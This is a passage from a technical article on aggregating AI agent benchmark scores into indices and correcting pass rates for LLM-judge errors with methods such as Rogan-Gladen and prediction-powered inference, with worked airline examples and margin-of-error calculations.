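Using ranks avoids the problem of combining scores measured in different units. An evaluator can rank the agents on each benchmark and average their ranks, or compute a win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons an agent wins. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses win rates to compare four scaffolds, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. When every agent has a result on every benchmark, win rate and mean rank produce the same order.

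Both have a weakness that shows up when the field changes. Suppose agent X beats agent Y on three of five benchmarks. X leads with a mean rank of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then agent Z arrives, which is worse than Y on all five benchmarks but better than X on two:

| Agent | Rank on benchmarks 1 to 3 | Rank on benchmarks 4 and 5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

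Y now leads because Z pushed X down to third place on two benchmarks. A company could exploit this by entering weak variants of its own agent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better formula can't remove this kind of trouble altogether. Arrow's theorem is about elections, but it applies here if benchmarks are the voters and agents the candidates. With three or more agents, no rule that uses only each benchmark's ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

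- It produces a consistent overall order for every possible set of rankings.
- An agent that is ahead of another on every benchmark is ahead of it overall.
- The order of two agents depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

Mean rank violates the condition about pairs, as happened when agent Z was added. Ordering each pair by which agent wins on more benchmarks meets that condition but can fail to produce an overall ranking. If three benchmarks rank the agents X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two benchmarks.

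The theorem covers only rules that ignore how far apart the agents' scores are on each benchmark. An average of raw scores on fixed scales uses those differences, and adding an agent can't change the order of the others. But the average assumes that ten points on one benchmark are worth as much as ten points on another, or that the weights correctly reflect their relative worth. Evaluators who use ranks avoid that assumption but accept that the order of two agents may depend on which others are included.

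Elo ratings share the weakness of ranks. If every agent meets every other equally often, the standard way of fitting the ratings orders agents by total wins, so Y would also overtake X in the example. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by freezing a model's Elo for the index when it adds the model. Models added later can't change the frozen rating, but models added at different times have faced different opponents.

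### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine evaluations. These are the components that Artificial Analysis lists for version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

| Category (25% each) | Evaluation | Weight | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Panels of three LLM judges |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Script |
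| | GDP.pdf | 5% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tests and GPT-6 Luna |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Tests |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | The benchmark's own grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | GPT-5.6 Luna |

LLM judges grade all or part of the evaluations that make up 60% of the index's weight, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is the only judge for 30%. AA-Briefcase uses one panel of judges to check criteria and another to compare two submissions, each with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge from the panel makes each decision, so the judging is spread across companies but not decided by majority vote. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, accuracy at 10% and avoidance of false answers at 5%.

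Artificial Analysis changes the index often. Between version 4.1 in June 2026 and version 5.0 in October, it replaced or revised every component. It also changed the category weights. Tests of agents made up 34% of the index in June and 30% in September, and now make up 25% under the new name "knowledge work". Scores from different versions are not on the same scale. When version 4.0 came out in January, The Decoder reported that the top score was 50, compared with 73 under the previous version.

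September 2026 offers a rare look at the same models under two versions within a week. On 3 September, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted scores that Artificial Analysis had given OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. The company then released version 4.3 in time to announce a tie for first place on 9 September:

| Model | Score quoted on 3 September | Score under version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
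| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

When Artificial Analysis revised its index, GPT-6 Astra went from five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 to level with it. It also went from level with GPT-5.6 Sol to six points ahead, so a customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol to Astra would have seen a gain only on the new index. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis added two harder, more realistic components, dropped one that had become too easy and improved some of the grading. For version 4.3, it replaced two other components and changed the scaffold for the terminal tasks. The published totals don't show how much each change contributed to these shifts.

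Changing the judge models alone seems to matter less. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges of three components with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated a fourth component. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points.

Outsiders can check the index's arithmetic but can't recompute it from scratch, because some of its evaluations have private tasks or answers. In version 4.3, these evaluations had 45% of the weight. Keeping this material private also makes the scores more trustworthy, because it is harder for AI companies to train models on the answers.

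An overall score recalculated from the category scores doesn't always match the official one exactly. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, recalculates the four category scores for a public gallery of model designs. Mistral Large 4 has 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05, while its official total is 26.0. Raschka warns that the two can differ because Artificial Analysis keeps updating the published AA-Briefcase Elo but uses a frozen value in the official total. A drift of 40 Elo points would put the recalculated total off by 0.3.

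### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index (ECI) in a very different way. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41, and most models have results on only some of them. A plain average would reward a model for having taken easier tests. The ECI instead borrows item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

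$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to get from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

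Epoch AI uses the table of scores to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives a 90% range for every other model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about a model's capability.

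The ECI's weights come from the fit rather than being chosen by hand. A benchmark result has more influence if scores on that benchmark rise steeply with capability, have little noise, and the benchmark's difficulty is close to the model's level. The ECI has no judge model of its own, so it relies on the grader each benchmark used. Because it estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, results for a new model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore other models' scores. Adding a model can also change other models' scores under min-max normalisation.

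Epoch AI publishes the code, so an outsider with the benchmark scores can repeat the calculation. This is an advantage over the Intelligence Index for anyone who wants to test a different set of benchmarks. Checking the scores themselves would still require rerunning the benchmarks.

The two indices also rest on different ideas of what they measure. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues distinguish a formative index, whose components define the thing measured, from a reflective one, whose components are all signs of a single hidden quantity. The Intelligence Index fits the formative description, since dropping coding would change what "intelligence" means on it. The ECI assumes a hidden general capability, so dropping a benchmark should make the estimate less precise without changing its meaning. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that this assumption can fail because some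 benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty holds for both. The paper's model uses four skill axes instead of one.

### When the choice of weights matters

For two agents, the difference in their weighted means is the sum of w_j d_j, where d_j is the gap between them on sub-score j. If one agent is ahead on every sub-score, all the gaps have the same sign and no set of weights can reverse the order. The weights can change the order when each agent leads on at least one sub-score and the totals are close. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries and found that most methods gave similar rankings. The rankings differed for countries with unbalanced profiles, like the airline's uneven agent, and under methods that derive the weights from the data.

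In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents in psychology experiments, changing the weights of the sub-scores did not change how the models ranked. Four inexpensive models each completed ten experiments in a web browser, ten times per experiment. The overall score gave 15% weight to whether the agent finished, 35% to its accuracy and 50% to whether its data showed patterns typical of people, such as cooperating after a partner has cooperated. The order of the four models stayed the same with weights of 10-30-60, 20-40-40 and 0-0-100, the last of which is a demanding test because it drops two of the three sub-scores.

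But the order did change when the researchers changed which sessions to average. Many agents stopped early and left too little data to test for the human patterns:

| Model | All 100 sessions | Measurable sessions only | Number measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |

Qwen3-VL gained 22 points and passed GPT-5.4 nano. Fernandez and colleagues use all sessions for the official ranking because leaving out unfinished ones would reward a model for giving up. Third and fourth place depended on how the researchers treated missing data, so a reader who saw only the check on the weights would wrongly conclude that the whole ranking was robust.

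Zhang and colleagues also found that the coding scaffold OpenCode consistently came first, while the middle ranks depended on which models and benchmarks were compared. To rank the scaffolds, they divided each scaffold's score by the best scaffold's score for each model and benchmark, averaged these ratios over benchmarks, and took the geometric mean across models. The geometric mean lowers the result of a scaffold that works badly with one model more than a plain average would.

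Some evaluators try to avoid choosing weights by giving each competitor the weights that suit it best. Wong and colleagues do this for 39 organisations, provided that no organisation scores above 1 under the chosen weights. Seven organisations reached the maximum, several of them with nearly all the weight on a single metric. The method therefore can't distinguish an organisation that does well on all metrics from one that does well on only one.

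### One number or a profile

One argument for a single score is that buyers have to choose one agent. If a report gives them only nine scores, they will combine them in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect. A fixed index also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the benchmarks where its model does best. Individual benchmarks become too easy as models improve, but a scale that links many of them can track progress for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses such a scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress.

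The argument for reporting a profile of sub-scores instead of a single total is that no publisher knows what each reader needs. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this by offering separate indices for different professions. Its finance and accounting index gives a 30% weight to knowledge work by agents and 25% to business knowledge. A total can also be hard to interpret. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on each benchmark.

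Profiles can also predict performance better than an overall score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate what each task demands, then derives an ability profile for each of 15 language models. The profiles predict how a model will do on new tasks, including kinds of task outside the original set. For an airline, a prediction of how well a model will handle rebooking requests would be more useful than the model's place in a general ranking.

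Publishing the sub-scores next to the total serves both kinds of reader and takes little extra work. Fernandez and colleagues do this and treat the separate scores as the main result. With the sub-scores, the airline can apply its own rule, such as excluding any agent that scores below 95% on policy compliance and choosing the remaining agent with the most correct bookings.

A reader can sometimes narrow the choice without weighting the sub-scores. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) keep capability and energy use separate, because a weak model can get a good ratio of the two if it uses little energy. They discard a configuration if another one scores at least as high, uses no more energy, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. This removed 61 of 82 configurations. For example, on one graphics card, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning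 scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

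## How judge errors distort a pass rate, and how to correct for them

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. A judge's mistakes change the pass rate in a predictable way, so anyone who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true rate. The difficulty is measuring those error rates for the particular agent being graded.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the score

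Let p be the share of runs that really succeeded. The judge passes a share Se of those successes (its sensitivity, which is the same as recall) and fails a share Sp of the failures (its specificity). The passes it reports are therefore a mixture of real successes, p × Se, and false passes, (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The observed pass rate q is the sum:

$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose an airline's judge has an Se of 0.9 and an Sp of 0.8. An agent that completes 30% of its requests gets 27 points from real successes and 14 from false passes, so its pass rate is 41%. An agent that completes 50% gets 45 + 10 = 55%. Both look better than they are, and the 20-point gap between them has shrunk to 14. Rearranging the formula shows why:

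$$q = (1-Sp) + p\,(Se+Sp-1)$$

An agent that fails every request still scores 1 − Sp, or 20%. Each percentage point of true success adds only Se + Sp − 1 points to that score, or 0.7. Statisticians call this slope Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance. The hypothetical grader that agreed with people on 82 of 100 runs had an Se of 0.95 but an Sp of only 0.30. Its J is 0.25, so a 20-point gap between two agents' true success rates would shrink to 5 points in their scores.

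Judge errors can raise or lower an agent's pass rate. With an Se of 0.9 and an Sp of 0.8, the observed rate is too high for agents with a true rate below 67% and too low for agents above it. An agent that completes 90% of its requests would score 83%.

### Inverting the formula

Solving for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For an observed pass rate of 41%, the corrected rate is (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for LLM judges and added a confidence interval.

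Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. If J is 0.7, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.4 points in the estimate, and if J is 0.2 it becomes 5 points. When Se + Sp equals 1, the judge passes the same share of runs whatever the agent's true pass rate, so the formula cannot recover that rate. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a negative rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that screened the conversations of agents in commercial use reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. From a reported defect rate of zero, the formula can only return zero or less, so the judge's report of no defects put no limit on the true rate.

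Nobody knows Se and Sp exactly. The airline has to estimate them from runs that people have labelled, and that sample adds its own error. For n runs with only a judge's verdict, plus m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

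The first term in the brackets comes from the judged runs and the other two from the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 41% of 1,000 runs, and both the judge and the airline's staff grade another 200, of which 60 are successes and 140 failures. If the airline knew Se and Sp exactly, its 95% interval would be 30% plus or minus 4.4 points. Because it has to estimate them from the labels, the margin is 8.6 points. Judging an unlimited number of further runs would reduce the margin only to 7.4 points.

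The staff's 200 labels alone would give 30% plus or minus 6.4 points. Adding the judge makes the estimate worse because the Rogan-Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out that 60 of the 200 labelled runs succeeded. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats the labels alone. If Se and Sp are equal and judged runs are unlimited, both must be at least about 0.85, and at that level the judge helps only if the true rate is near 50%. If both are 0.9, it helps for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to beat the labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot test.

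### When errors differ between agents

The correction also assumes that Se and Sp are the same for every agent. Suppose they aren't. Agent A completes 40% of its requests, and the judge has its usual Se of 0.9 and Sp of 0.8. Agent B completes only 30%, but its failures are more convincing, so Sp is 0.7 for its runs:

| Agent | True rate | From real successes | From false passes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
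| A | 40% | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 21% | 48% |

The agents have equal observed pass rates, so applying any single correction to both gives equal estimates. With A's error rates, both estimates are 40%. If the judge passed slightly more of B's failures, with an Sp of 0.65, B would lead by 3.5 points before the correction and by 5 points after it, because dividing by J, which restores a true lead to its full size, also enlarges a false one.

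This can happen when the judge is less capable than the agents. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the extreme case, in which a judge model's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. A better model loses a point each time it is right and the key is wrong. If every competitor correctly answers all the questions the key gets right, plus some that it gets wrong, the key ranks the competitors in exactly the reverse of their true order.

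*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested whether judges' error rates differ between agents, using AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs with expert labels. When agents were compared on the same tasks, error rates differed for 9 of 15 automated evaluators, or for 5 after correcting for the number of tests. The judges were more likely to accept a failed run if it came from a stronger agent. They also accepted 23% to 26% of failures on tasks that at least one other agent had solved, compared with 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved. Weaker agents fail more of the tasks that others solve, which raises their overall false-pass rate and works against the judges' leniency towards stronger agents. An agent's overall false-pass rate therefore depends on which tasks it fails as well as on how convincing its failures are.

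In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) answered Lee and colleagues with a case in which a shared correction made a comparison much worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared Rogan-Gladen correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Separate corrections for the two models gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which contains the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better.

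Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before relying on a shared correction. A large difference is a good reason to reject the correction, but a small one doesn't prove that the correction is safe. On MMLU-Pro's math questions, the data were compatible with equal J for both models. The true difference in accuracy was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

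### Joining many verdicts to a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced for scientific data in general, doesn't need Se or Sp. It takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of runs and adjusts it by the judge's average error on a small set that people have also labelled:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \hat q + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

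Here y_j is the human label on labelled run j and ŷ_j is the judge's verdict on it, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the airline's case, the judge passes 82 of the 200 labelled runs and the staff pass 60, so the judge's pass rate is 11 percentage points too high. Subtracting 11 points from the judge's 41% pass rate on the other 1,000 runs gives a corrected rate of 30%. The correction works however biased the judge is, provided that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored.

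A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate and moves it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets:

$$\hat p_{\lambda} = \bar y + \lambda\left(\hat q - \bar{\hat y}\right)$$

The bars mark averages over the labelled runs. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. A good judge deserves a high λ and a poor one a λ near zero, which is why PPI++ copes better with a poor judge than Rogan-Gladen does. Here the best value is about 0.5. These are the airline's options, all calculated for the same 1,000 judged and 200 labelled runs:

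| Method | Estimate | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 41% | ±3.0 |
| Human labels only | 30% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 30% | ±8.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | ±6.3 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 30% | ±5.1 |

The raw rate has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that's wrong. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the original method never has a higher variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance for pass-or-fail verdicts.

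They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, hiding 90% of the votes and using LLM judges in their place. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The usual formula, using only the 41 to 49 votes left in each comparison, would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

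Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference fails when the labels come from a different set of runs. Suppose the airline reuses labels from an older agent that completed 50% of its requests. The judge overcounted that agent by only 5 points, so prediction-powered inference would estimate the new agent's completion rate at 36% instead of 30%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 30%, as long as Se and Sp had not changed.

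The airline can draw the labelled runs at random from the new agent's runs, as PPI++ requires, but it can't ensure that every agent is equally likely to fool the judge, as Rogan-Gladen requires. This favours PPI++ with fresh labels for each agent, and leaves Rogan-Gladen for cases where only old labels exist. PPI++ can still be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval missed the true value.

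### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels the best possible correction could replace. They considered unbiased estimates from pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of labels. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between labels and verdicts. However many runs the judge grades, each human label can do the work of at most

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

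labels. For the airline's judge, ρ² is about 0.43, so 200 labels can do the work of at most 348. With 1,000 judged runs they do the work of 310.

Their main theorem is about new models that may be better than the judge. It covers a judge that agrees with people on at least half the runs, but on no larger a share than the agent completes successfully, which makes the judge no more accurate than a script that passes every run. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, and adding the judge can make an estimate at most as precise as doubling the number of labels would. The invented grader with 82% agreement is barely more accurate than such a script. Its ρ² is 0.11, so 100 labels combined with its verdicts would give about the same precision as 112 labels alone.

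In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to four, so larger savings are possible where checking a task is much easier than doing it. Looking up a reservation is easier than handling the conversation that led to it, so there is reason to expect larger savings from judges that can inspect the database. Verdicts given as probabilities also helped somewhat.

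Pass rates need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with people on 85% of runs can still misstate a pass rate by up to 15 points in either direction, so its raw verdicts are certain to rank two agents correctly only if their pass rates differ by more than 30 points. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons with no real difference. Even with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement, statistical tests on raw pass-or-fail verdicts reported a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

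One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses simulated scores to show how a biased judge can hide an improvement. A developer changes a prompt so that the system writes more plainly, which also makes its answers shorter. The judge favours long answers, so its bias affects only one side of the comparison, and its scores show no improvement. Yet its agreement with human labels looks excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After a correction based on 15 labelled items per version, the new prompt is ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

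Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, discarding it if ρ² is below about 0.2, and labelling at least 30 items per agent. The developer must tune the judge's prompt on data other than the labelled items. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

### Margins of error for an agent's score

Even a perfect judge leaves a margin of error, because a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks an agent could face. If an agent completes 60% of 50 tasks, one run each, the 95% margin is

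$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many tasks. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, report scores without any such interval.

Repeating runs of the same tasks narrows the margin of error less than adding tasks does. Suppose half of the variance in the 50 results comes from some tasks being harder than others and half from chance within each task. Five runs per task would cut the margin from 14 points to 10.5, and no number of runs would cut it below 9.6. Treating the 250 runs as 250 separate tasks would give a margin of 6 points, which is far too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

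The same 250 runs also give a margin of about 4 points for how much the score would move if the agent repeated exactly these 50 tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports both this interval and the one for a different choice of tasks, and shows the latter on its leaderboard. A reader who sees only "±4" can't tell which of the two it is.

Related tasks widen the margin further. If the 50 requests are ten situations with five variants each, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin grows from 14 points to 24. The usual way to account for this is a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measures how much the score varies. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this with 931 runs from 289 tasks. However, the bootstrap needs a reasonable number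 of groups. In one of Arawjo's tests with 20 items, a simple version produced 95% intervals that contained the true difference only 88% of the time.

Rerunning the judge measures another source of variation, which is often small. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent's evaluation five times, most of the variation came from whether the agent completed the tasks rather than from the judge's scores. Repetition doesn't reveal the judge's systematic errors, so a margin of error based on reruns excludes them.

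A complete interval for a corrected score has to account for uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) demonstrates this in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether items in different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values of Se and Sp within their uncertainty, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula.

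When two agents are compared on the same tasks, the margin of error should be calculated from the difference between their results on each task. Suppose the agents score 60% and 50% on 50 tasks, with seven tasks solved only by the first agent and two only by the second. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a margin of 19 points on the 10-point lead. Pairing the results by task reduces the margin to 11 points, because the 41 tasks on which the agents had the same result no longer add noise. The lead could still be due to chance, since it is smaller than the margin.

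### What has to be published, and what can't be checked

To apply any of this, a reader needs more than a pass rate and a statement that the judge agrees well with people:

- The number of tasks, the number of runs per task and any groups of related tasks.
- For each agent, the four counts that compare the judge with people: shared passes, false passes, false fails and shared fails.
- How the evaluators chose the labelled runs, and whether they also used them to tune the judge.
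- The correction they applied, if any, and which sources of error the interval covers.
- Each agent's result on each task, so that readers can pair them.

The four counts matter most because Se, Sp, kappa and ρ² can all be calculated from them. If a publisher reports only a pass rate of 48% and an agreement rate of 85%, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 33% to 63%, assuming the 85% holds for this agent's runs.

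The formulas can't test some of the assumptions they depend on. Labels from one agent's runs can't show that the judge's error rates will hold for the next agent. The study of AI reviewers describes its own similar assumption as plausible but untested, because none of its labelled pairs were between two human reviewers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that evaluators report a range of possible scores and ranks when their labels don't cover the agent in question. Evaluators then give up a definite ranking, but that ranking would have rested on a guess. The intervals also don't show whether the benchmark's tasks resemble the requests an airline's customers make.

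All the corrections also assume that the human label is correct, which can be doubtful, as the disagreements between Im's two raters showed. If the airline's staff overlook the unwanted $35 bag in the Denver booking, they will label the run a success, and a judge that fails the run because of the bag will be counted as wrong.

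## Automated graders compared with human labels

AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the main template for studies that check automated judges of agents against human labels. It contains 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. An expert reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether it had repeated itself. The researchers scored 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own grading rules against these labels.

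Im notes in a review of earlier work that the rules under-reported success. This happens whenever an agent reaches the goal in a form that doesn't match the one answer or end state a rule checks for. Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure of a judge because a developer who trains a new agent on the runs a judge passed wants few failures among them. They gave their judges the final state of the browser and, in some cases, a record of the agent's steps. Later work on phone agents tested both of these choices.

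### Thirty judges for phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* extends the design to agents that operate Android phones. Its data set, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents in 59 apps, on tasks from six existing benchmarks. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four of them grading each run independently. Pairs of graders agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 53% of the runs successful, so a script that passed every run would match the human labels 53% of the time.

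The researchers adapted five grading methods from earlier benchmarks, wrote a simple sixth one and tried each with five judge models. The methods differ mainly in what the judge model gets to see. This is the accuracy of the resulting 30 judges, in per cent:

| Method | What the judge model sees | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
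| A3, final state | Last screenshot and a text description of the screen | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, to check against sub-goals that a model lists first | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| AndroidArena | Text log of actions and screen contents | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen contents and a summary of the steps | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
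| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| Simple baseline | The actions and up to 48 screenshots | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy ranges from 76.4%, the lowest in the table, to 90.8%, the second highest, depending on the judging method. A benchmark that names its judge model but not its method therefore omits a choice that can change the judge's accuracy by up to 14 points.

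More elaborate methods did not reliably outperform the simple baseline, which was significantly more accurate than a borrowed method in 15 of 25 comparisons on the same judge model and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline tied with SPA-Bench while using 3,500 tokens per run instead of 21,900. The number of screenshots mattered more than the design of the pipeline. When the baseline showed GPT-5-mini only the last screenshot, its accuracy was 83.8%, seven points lower than with up to 48 screenshots. Adding a text description of each screen helped little.

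Whether the method or the judge model matters more depends on which methods are compared. Across all 30 judges, the method accounts for 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model for 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which were the weakest, the method accounts for 11% and the model for 49%. The researchers decided to exclude those methods after seeing the results, so they present this second analysis only as a check.

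The judge models' confidence ratings were not useful for spotting their mistakes. The baseline prompt requires a confidence level with each verdict, and every model's rating was "high" at least 95% of the time and never "low". A developer who wanted to send only the doubtful runs to a human reviewer would have had almost no basis for choosing them.

### Which accuracy measure predicts a faithful ranking

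A judge used for a leaderboard must rank agents in the right order. To test this, the researchers treated each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks as a separate entry, giving 24 entries with human-labeled success rates between 14% and 89%. They ranked the entries by each judge's pass rates and compared these rankings with the human one. An entry's rank varied by up to 13 places depending on the judge.

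They also asked which measure of a judge's accuracy goes with a faithful ranking. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders, gave these results across the 30 judges:

| Accuracy measure | Correlation with a faithful ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
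| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

In the last column, a more negative number means that judges with a higher score misstated the success rates less. Two of the measures are new here. With P for precision, R for recall, and Se, Sp and J as in the correction formulas, they are

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{Se+Sp}{2} = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

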